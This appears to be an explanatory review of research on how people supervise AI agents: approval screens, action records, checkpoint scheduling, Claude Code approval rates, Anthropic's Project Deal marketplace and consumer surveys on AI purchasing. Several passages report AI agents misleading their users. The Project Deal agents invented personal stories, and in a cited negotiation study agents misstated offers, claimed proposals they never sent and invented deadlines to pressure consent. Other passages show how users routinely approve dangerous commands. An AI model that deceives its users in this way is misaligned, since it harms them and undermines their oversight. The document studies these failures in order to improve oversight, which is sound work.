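Some people noticed a possible problem but did nothing about it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another accepted five of the six tuna recipes as "probably good enough". That standard is sensible for dinner ideas but would be too low for a list of allergens.

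### Three shorter summaries

In the second study, 12 employees, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were right. They could also say that they didn't have enough information. The full record was always available, but the researchers added one of three summaries, which they had made by hand:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order, as linked boxes.
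- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed what a right answer required and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
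| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each type of summary was tested on its own three tasks, so the specification may have had the easier ones. Participants' comments give a better reason to be wary of flowcharts. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, much as participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans that looked sensible. But an agent can follow the right steps and still read the wrong price from the page.

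People also struggled without the sequence. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The researchers then built a new record around the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Icons beside each requirement linked to the relevant text and screenshots.

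Twelve other employees each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new record and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgment | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
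| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The paper doesn't give the last row, but these are the counts that reproduce its averages.

**Time** improved most when people caught an error, by about 41 seconds. With so few participants, even this saving could be due to chance.

Accuracy rose by two judgments out of 48 because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary record. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either record, so overreliance stayed at 46%.

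People's confidence was a worse guide to accuracy with the new record. With the ordinary record, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have made sense. With the new record, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so such rechecking would have helped much less. These figures are rough because they rest on only 11 missed errors per record.

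The researchers acknowledge that the green check marks may be partly responsible. They based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check. Someone who scans the marks therefore accepts the agent's assessment of its own work.

Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the two records. At home, few people would redo a task they had delegated to avoid doing it.

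### Records at the moment of approval

A record of an agent's actions can prevent harm if the user sees the relevant part before approving another action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval screen should show. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know that the agent copied the full rows.

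Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. Each of the four screens had 20 participants.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
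| Details, original instruction and full record | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen added a sentence connecting the earlier steps to the request, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After adjustment, it did about 8 percentage points better than the full record, but the plausible range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

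Confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the last screen than with the full record, unlike in the study with the green check marks. Hossain and colleagues designed the sentence to come from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account. The sentence described the consequence without saying whether the user had allowed it, so people had to judge that themselves. Designers could reasonably copy both features, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that these features caused the different results.

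Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which would keep most people alert. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand has much less reason to read each screen.

### How often an agent should pause

Designers can also change how often people have to check. *Plan-Then-Execute* found little benefit in having users approve every step. *When Should Users Check?* found that a few well-placed pauses for checking saved time compared with checking everything at the end.

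The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually read the record from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed checking.

From this, the researchers built a method that places pauses where they should minimize the total time. It uses the probability that each step succeeds and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo steps. In the experiment's shopping task, they assumed the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, which gave it about a 34% chance (0.875⁸) of getting all eight right.

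Each step of the eight-step shopping task took about 20 seconds to redo. If the agent makes a mistake in step 1 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes about 160 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only four, which takes about 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes in step 8, pausing after step 4 only adds time.

The results followed the same pattern. Pauses cut total time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This favors checking soon after the agent starts, when it may have misunderstood the request.

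The experiment doesn't show how many pauses are best in general. Its 48 participants compared the scheduled pauses only with a check at the end, and six of their seven trials contained a mistake. The method also assumes that people notice a mistake when they check, but in 5 of 40 trials in the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify a mistake.

The method measures only time, so an unwanted purchase would count as a few seconds of extra work. The researchers suggest that future versions could also include money and other losses, and require a check before any high-stakes action.

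People don't necessarily review an agent's approval prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, writing rules in advance cut the average number of prompts in a simulated day from 18.0 to 10.9. The people who wrote rules still let through 148 actions that went beyond the request, 133 of which they had personally approved. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the prompt appeared.

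### What happens over hundreds of sessions

An hour-long lab study is too short to show how habits develop. The best long-term figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

| | Newer users | Experienced users | Counted as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | Sessions |
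| The user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% | Turns |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn is about 45 seconds. One session can contain many turns, so the two rows can't be compared directly.

Anthropic's research suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

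Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. These users are also unusually active. Anthropic published the figures five months after the earliest of them signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked supervising the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

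Judging by newer figures, manual approval looks like a formality. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so habits have plenty of time to form.

### Two readings of fewer approvals

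People who approve fewer actions individually may have learned when checking is worthwhile, or they may have stopped paying attention.

The rise in interruptions supports the first reading, as does the fact that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. They evidently still object when they see a real decision to make. They may have rejected some workable plans, though, because they preferred another approach.

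Programmers also have a good reason not to approve every step, because they can often run the code, test it and compare it with the old version before releasing it. Anthropic warns that the shift away from approving each step may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work is harder. A shopper usually can't test a hotel room before the agent pays for it. Approving everything automatically would therefore be riskier for the shopper than for the programmer, even if both watched the results equally closely.

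The best evidence for the second reading is an experiment in Anthropic's announcement. The company paid for 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The company didn't say in its announcement whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random, so some of the decline may be because people who clicked quickly saw more prompts. But 86% of the testers approved a command they should have rejected, and people using their own computers seem unlikely to catch nearly all such commands.

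People's own descriptions also support the second reading. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews when in a hurry. In the screening for a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 people said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

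Even an attentive user sometimes can't judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Eighty involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically, and 31 involved prompts too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show which files the script will change. The prompt itself has to describe what will happen to the files, because users can't learn this by reading more carefully.

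The 97% approval rate fits either reading because it combines harmless and harmful requests, as the acceptance rate did in the earlier shopping example. To tell which reading is right, researchers would need to know how often people at each level of experience approve each kind. If users have learned when to check, they should get faster at handling harmless requests but still slow down for risky ones, and catch at least as many harmful requests as before. If their attention has faded, they should speed up on all requests and catch fewer harmful ones.

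A good study would follow the same people for several months as they did their own work, so that researchers could distinguish changes in people's habits from the effect of some people giving up on the agent. With participants' consent, the study would occasionally show them a request they ought to reject, and would block the action if they approved it.

Ordinary usage records will now be harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so a further fall in manual approvals may reflect that setting rather than a change in users' trust.

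### Expectations that carry over to new tasks

People also use the same assistant for different kinds of task, and their experience with one task can affect how far they trust the assistant with the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI on checking grammar, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on the picture questions. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

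Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Higher estimates made people more likely to let the AI answer, while confidence in their own ability made them less likely to.

Someone whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. For example, if two people finished the grammar task with estimates of 50% and 90%, their first estimates for the trip-planning task would differ by about 12 to 17 points, before either had seen the AI plan anything.

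Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. Suppose a person starts with an estimate of 60% and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. Under the rule, one wrong answer should lower the estimate by 60/(4 + 1), or 12 points, to 48%. At half speed, it would fall only to 54%.

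Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because they consider the tasks unrelated. This seems too strict, since an AI's skill at one task is at least weak evidence of its skill at another. Some of the link between people's estimates on different tasks may come from optimistic people giving high estimates on every task. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's next starting estimate when the analysis left out their earlier estimates, so experience probably did carry over.

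This could lead to overreliance when an assistant is much better at a person's everyday tasks than at their rare ones. Someone whose assistant has written good emails for months may at first trust it too much with booking travel, and would then correct that impression slowly. Participants in the experiment learned the right answer after each of a task's ten rounds, while a traveler who books two trips a year would need five years to see ten results.

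## Agents that bargained for their owners without asking

People may never notice some of an agent's shortcomings, however often they use it. Someone whose agent sells a bicycle learns the price, but not what a better agent would have got for it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them, and Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. Those people got worse deals, and their survey answers gave little sign that they had noticed.

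### Four copies of one market

The employees were volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. In December 2025, the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. Its owner later received a gift card for $100, plus what the agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

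The market ran for a week in Slack, a workplace messaging program. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language, and once trading began they never consulted their owners, even to approve a sale. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once:

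| Market | Model behind each agent | Staff could watch | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus | No | No |

Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In markets B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting either one. Many had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the two models' results for the same owner with the same belongings. Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after they had answered a survey.

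In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The average person took part in 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales.

### Two more deals and better prices

These are Anthropic's estimates of the effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

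| | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median item cost $12, so the gain on each deal was about a fifth of a typical price. Over five or six deals, that adds up to about $14, not counting the deals that a Haiku agent failed to make.

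The price estimates are fairly rough, and the seller's gain could plausibly be anything from about 30 cents to $5. The estimates also cover only completed deals, and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic points out that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates might overstate the model's effect on prices.

The gains also came partly at other people's expense. A seller's extra $2.68 came from a buyer, so giving everyone Opus would not have made everyone $2.68 richer. Opus agents may also have taken some of their two extra deals from Haiku agents.

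The clearest example is the sale of a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repair. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, the seller's agent suggested $75. The buyer, Rowan, had told Claude to bargain like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and in that voice it brought up the tires and a faulty latch and offered $55. The agents settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got only $38.

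That $27 difference is ten times the average gain for sellers, so the bicycle sale shows how much the model might matter in one deal rather than its usual effect. Each price also came from a single negotiation, and a repeat with the same models could have ended differently.

### What the owners noticed

For the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets. Unlike ordinary customers, they could compare several outcomes for the same belongings.

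Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. An average near the middle doesn't guarantee that the deals were fair, though. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, and a Haiku agent sold for too little and paid too much, both kinds of deal would be unfair to its owner, but their ratings would fall on opposite sides of 4 and cancel out.

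People's satisfaction with deals made by Opus was 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale (p = 0.378). The plausible range runs from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so there could still be a difference that people would care about.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 respondents who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market.

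If each of the 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, would occur about 34% of the time. The result is therefore poor evidence that people noticed which agent had served them better.

The result is equally poor evidence that participants couldn't perceive the inequality. The true share of such employees who would prefer their Opus market could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Even if the true share were 70%, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. Anthropic's statement that the inequality was "imperceptible to the participants" is therefore too strong.

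The ranking also measured more than whether people noticed the prices. An owner might notice that the Haiku agent had overpaid but still prefer its results because it had found a book they wanted.

### Why satisfied owners may have done badly

Suppose the bicycle's owner would have accepted $30. A sale at $38 gets rid of a broken bicycle for $8 more than that, so the owner has good reason to be pleased. The owner can't tell from the sale that $27 is missing. People can judge a deal against what they hoped for, but to judge the agent they would also need to know what other deals it could have made.

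An experiment with people who bargained for themselves shows how much a later offer can improve on a deal that people were fairly happy with. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) paired up Americans to negotiate the sale of a web address. People who kept their original agreement rated their satisfaction at 4.90 out of 7. In other pairs, a chatbot interviewed each side in confidence after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that would take effect only if both accepted it.

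Both sides accepted the chatbot's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%), and average satisfaction in this group was 5.64. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The chatbot mostly added terms that people had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of an interview or from hearing that the new deal was good for both sides. Even so, a deal could be rated 4.90 even though most pairs would have traded it for another one.

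People may also prefer an arrangement that earns them less. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three, with the chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of AI help, which they could use or ignore on every turn:

- **An advisor** recommended a move, which the player could change.
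- **A coach** commented on the player's own plan.
- **A delegate** made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it.

When asked which AI they would want next time, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's total gains, from about 54% of the maximum possible to about 62%. The evidence for this is weak because the p-value was 0.033 before correcting for the three comparisons and 0.10 afterwards, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took about ten of them, which probably hurt the advisor and the coach more than the delegate.

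Preferring the advisor can be reasonable, since some people value making their own decisions more than a few extra chips. But a company that chose between these designs by asking users which they preferred could end up with the one that earned users less.

The volunteers in Project Deal also liked the service. Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like theirs. They said this after seeing their results but before exchanging any goods. Their employer, which makes Claude, ran the experiment. They were also trading with colleagues. One person wanted his agent to be friendly because it was "important to be thought of as nice", and people may have judged a coworker's price more kindly than a stranger's.

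Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. If the 46% refers to those who finished, it means 24 people. The share among all 69 would then be 35% if none of the missing 17 would pay, and 59% if all of them would. The prices and numbers of deals aren't affected, because Anthropic had them for everyone.

Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage because it ran the market four times. A company that runs a real service couldn't rerun its market, but it could compare the prices its different models get for similar goods, which a customer with one bicycle can't do.

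Differences between models may matter more as companies offer more shopping agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found in simulated negotiations that a weaker agent can cost its user money. In *Agentic Inequality* (2026), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues use the title phrase to mean the gaps in power and opportunity that could result from unequal access to capable agents. Current products still differ. In a test by Visa, agents failed nearly half the time, and Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest (Roberts, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, 2026).

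### Whether tougher instructions helped

Owners would have some control over the result if their instructions could make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, some people told their agents to be friendly, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The items that sold went for about $6 more, mostly because these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for that, Anthropic estimates the remaining effect at about $1, which isn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that also isn't significant.

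These results don't show that instructions are useless. Anthropic didn't assign the instructions at random, so people who asked for tough bargaining may have differed from the others in what they were selling or how much they wanted to sell it. The difference in their chance of a sale is also uncertain, with a plausible range from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 points higher.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied agents that bargained over a used Toyota, following instructions people had written. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. They found that the wording of the instructions mattered a lot, while better models made "not much of a difference".

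The studies may disagree because their tasks differed. Imas and colleagues asked people to write a full strategy, let them test it in simulations as often as they liked, and paid them according to how much their agents won. Project Deal's participants had a short chat about their belongings and perhaps mentioned a bargaining style. Their agents also had to find someone to trade with, which a stronger model might do better, whereas the agents bargaining over cars in Imas and colleagues' study were already paired as buyer and seller.

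If the car result holds more widely, giving every owner a good model wouldn't be enough to make their agents equally effective. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term "machine fluency" for skill at instructing an agent and reports that this skill varied from person to person. An owner who writes poor instructions could lose money without noticing, just as an owner with a poor model could.

*AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网 that relays Financial Times reporting, describes a September 2026 experiment in which Anthropic tested instructions again. Employees gave their agents a ranked list of books. Agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some more cooperative agents accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent would get one. An agent can't tell whether its owner would approve of that generosity unless it asks.

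### What asking the owner would have caught

One participant's agent, Claude, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice matched his taste extremely well, but Claude evidently had no information about what he owned. Asking him to confirm the purchase would almost certainly have prevented it, because he would have recognized the snowboard from its name.

The same confirmation would have helped Rowan much less. If asked to approve $65 for a bicycle, with up to $100 to spend, Rowan might well have said yes without knowing that the seller's agent would take $38 in another market. Although owners can easily recognize an item they don't want, they need something to compare a price with to know that it's high.

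An owner who approved the final deal also wouldn't see what their agent had said while negotiating it. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude invented such details because it was playing a person online. The outing went ahead and did no harm, but an owner might object to an agent making up stories in their name.

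Consulting the user during the negotiation could help more than only asking for approval at the end. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, with a language model playing the user. Agents that could consult the user before and during the negotiation, and needed consent to the final deal, won 13.7% more on average than agents that worked alone from written preferences. The gain was 7.0% when the user spoke only at the start, and there was no gain when the user gave only replies like "I'll leave it to you".

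In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent told the user something false, such as misstating the other side's offer, claiming to have sent a proposal it hadn't sent, or inventing a deadline. One agent told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. A simulation can't show whether real people would have questioned such a claim or given in to it. But asking users to confirm a deal does little to protect them if the agent has misstated the offer.

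Anthropic is considering how often a negotiating agent should consult its user, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited by 凤凰网. It has also explored having users sign a document stating the agent's task and rules. Users could have used such a document to forbid the agents in Project Deal from inventing stories, but it would have prevented the purchase of a second snowboard only if the agent's owner had thought to list the first.

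## What people say about AI purchases and what they do

Most of the volunteers in Project Deal said they would let an agent trade for them again, but they worked for the company that built it. Surveys of the general public seem to contradict each other. In January 2026, the consulting firm Accenture found that 74% of people would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. In February 2025, Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops, found that 66% of American shoppers would refuse to let AI buy for them, even to get a better deal.

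Opinions may have changed in those eleven months, but the two companies also asked very different questions. When people are told that the AI would pay without asking them, usually between about a tenth and a third say yes. There are far fewer figures on what people actually buy through AI. The best-known attempt to sell products inside a chatbot, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, attracted few buyers, though distrust was one of several possible reasons.

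### An agent or a best friend

Accenture surveyed 25,590 people online in 16 countries. WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* describes the respondents as active AI users, which Accenture defines as people who use generative AI at least once a week. But Accenture's own report, *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), gives the 74% as a share of all consumers and calls the sample representative.

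Someone can trust an agent more than a friend without wanting either to buy things for them. The traveler's best friend may have poor taste in luggage and not know the airline's size limit. In the same survey, 32% of people would let an agent choose a product if they could check it before paying, and 9% would let one complete purchases by itself within limits they had set. So at least 65% of people preferred the agent to their best friend but wouldn't let it buy things by itself.

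In Omnisend's *Two-Thirds of Shoppers Say ‘No’ to AI Shopping Assistants* (2025), 66% of 1,026 Americans surveyed said no to AI shopping assistants. Five months later, in Omnisend's *Nearly 60% of Americans Use Gen AI Tools for Online Shopping* (2025), only 32% were reluctant to let AI handle transactions. Omnisend (2026) then announced that 80% of 1,072 Americans were "okay" with AI completing purchases, up from 34% a year before.

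The 80% includes 29% who would want final approval and 22% who would allow only small purchases. The remaining 29% were mostly or fully comfortable with AI buying independently. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* reports that 8.29% were fully comfortable.

Suppose the traveler would let an agent buy things only if they could approve each purchase first. In February 2025, they might well have refused to let AI buy for them. A year later, with the same opinion, they would be among the 80% who were willing. If we leave out everyone who wanted final approval, the 2026 figure falls to 51%. If we also leave out those who would allow only small purchases, it falls to 29%, below the previous year's 34%.

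Omnisend's figure fell from 66% to 32% in five months, far more than the sampling error of about 3 points. But opinions rarely change that fast, and asking a different question could easily have caused the drop. The figures are compatible with a large change in opinion or with almost none.

### Whether the AI has to ask

Far more people say they would let an AI agent buy things for them when the question doesn't rule out approving the purchase first. In February 2026, Ipsos found that 4% of Americans born between 1946 and 1980 would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval. In roughly the same age group, YouGov found that 45% of Generation X and 33% of baby boomers were at least somewhat likely to let agents buy things for them, according to eMarketer's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*. Among people of all ages who were likely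 to use such an agent, 28% said they would need to approve purchases of any amount, so they would count as willing in YouGov's poll but not in Ipsos's.

Gartner and Forrester, two research firms that advise businesses, asked more specific questions. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 Americans and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for low-stakes products such as household supplies. That is about 35 people, so the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 15%. But 31% would let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies.

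Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes a survey of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. Some were comfortable with an agent filling a shopping cart, as the assistant in the mock shop did.

Gartner asked about who makes the decision, and Forrester asked about who makes the payment. A traveler who picks a suitcase and tells an agent to buy it from the cheapest shop delegates the payment but keeps the main decision. Another traveler might let the agent pick the suitcase but make the payment personally. A designer who treated both findings as general distrust of shopping agents might miss two products these people would be glad to use.

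Forrester's result also suggests that spending limits alone won't satisfy most people. But people may still use something that makes them uncomfortable. Forrester points out that Apple Pay took more than a decade to reach the point where one in four American online adults had used it in the past three months.

Later in 2026, a Morning Consult poll for Visa found that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (Money Talks News, 2026) adds that 65% would accept AI's help with gift ideas.

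| Pollster | Who answered | What the AI would do | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 25,590 people in 16 countries | Buy by itself within set limits | 9% |
| Gartner | 322 Americans | Decide what to buy, in the most favorable category | 11% |
| Ipsos | 1,500 Americans | Choose and buy without approval | 15% |
| Morning Consult | American adults | Handle transactions | 23% |
| Forrester | Online adults in three countries | Pay by itself within set limits | About 25% |
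| Ipsos | 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools | Buy automatically | 33% |
| Omnisend | 1,072 American shoppers | Complete purchases, with or without approval | 80% |

The 33% includes both people who had already let AI buy automatically and people who would consider it, which commits them to little. The Forrester figure includes everyone who wasn't uncomfortable, even those with no opinion. The first six results are therefore more consistent than they seem. Omnisend's result is much higher mostly because it includes people who want to approve the purchase.

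Most of the companies behind these surveys have something to sell. Accenture helps businesses prepare for AI agents. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reports that Croud, a marketing agency, found 69% of Americans were "open" to AI purchasing. But a sponsor's interests don't reliably predict its results. Visa is building ways for agents to pay, and its poll found that only 23% of people trusted them to do so. A sponsor's interests probably have more influence on which result it puts in the headline. Accenture, for example, could have led with the 9%.

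### How much people would let AI spend

Ipsos also asked about price. Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, gives the answers of 557 Americans who said that whether AI could buy for them would depend on the product or its cost:

| Price range | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Under $10 | 22% |
| $10 to $49 | 26% |
| $50 to $99 | 23% |
| $100 to $249 | 16% |
| $250 or more | 8% |

Wilson adds the first two rows and concludes that 48% would allow purchases under $50 without approval. This looks like a misreading, because more people chose $10 to $49 than chose under $10, and anyone who would let AI spend $30 would presumably let it spend $5. The rows make more sense as each person's upper limit.

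On that reading, about 95% of the 557 respondents would let AI make a very cheap purchase, 47% would allow one of $50 or more, and at most 24% would let it buy the traveler's $140 suitcase. If the 557 were part of Ipsos's poll of 1,500 Americans that month, they made up 37% of it, so that 24% is at most about 9% of the whole poll. Another 15% of the poll would let AI buy anything. That makes roughly a quarter of Americans who might let an agent buy the suitcase without asking, which is close to the Visa and Forrester results.

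Willingness also varies by country. In March 2026, 66% of people in China who had heard of AI tools had let AI make purchases automatically or would consider it, compared with 16% in Japan. Averages across many countries, like Accenture's, are therefore a poor guide to shoppers in any one of them.

### Purchases that people remember making

People's answers about what they have done should be more reliable than their answers about imaginary agents, but they can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, 38% of Omnisend's American respondents said they had completed a purchase inside ChatGPT without going to another website, even though Instant Checkout, the feature that made this possible, was less than four months old.

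Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults the following month and found that about half used chatbots. If 38% of adults had bought something inside ChatGPT, that would be about three-quarters of all chatbot users. Omnisend surveyed online shoppers, who may use chatbots more than other people. But Omnisend's *Handing shopping over to AI* found that only 63% of its American respondents had used generative AI for any shopping task in the past six months. For the 38% figure to be right, three in five of those users would have had to buy something in ChatGPT.

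That is hard to believe, because few shops were selling there and OpenAI staff had reportedly noticed that people weren't buying. Some respondents may have followed a link from ChatGPT to a shop and remembered it as a single purchase. Others may have answered carelessly.

Smaller figures may also be unreliable. EY (2026) reports that 16% of people in 23 countries had used AI that acts on their behalf in the past six months. Wilson reports that 9% of people across 15 countries had let AI buy something automatically, with 24% in India, 21% in China and 2% to 4% in the most cautious countries. A few careless answers could account for much of a 2% result. People may also count an ordinary subscription as an automatic AI purchase.

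People may also overstate how carefully they check. In a survey by the shopping company Product.ai, reported by WKBW, 86% of people who shop with AI said they verify its recommendations elsewhere before buying. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, almost a third of participants never opened an ordinary website to check the chatbot. The experiment used quiz questions, and people are probably more careful with their own money, but a survey can't measure how much more.

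### How Instant Checkout worked

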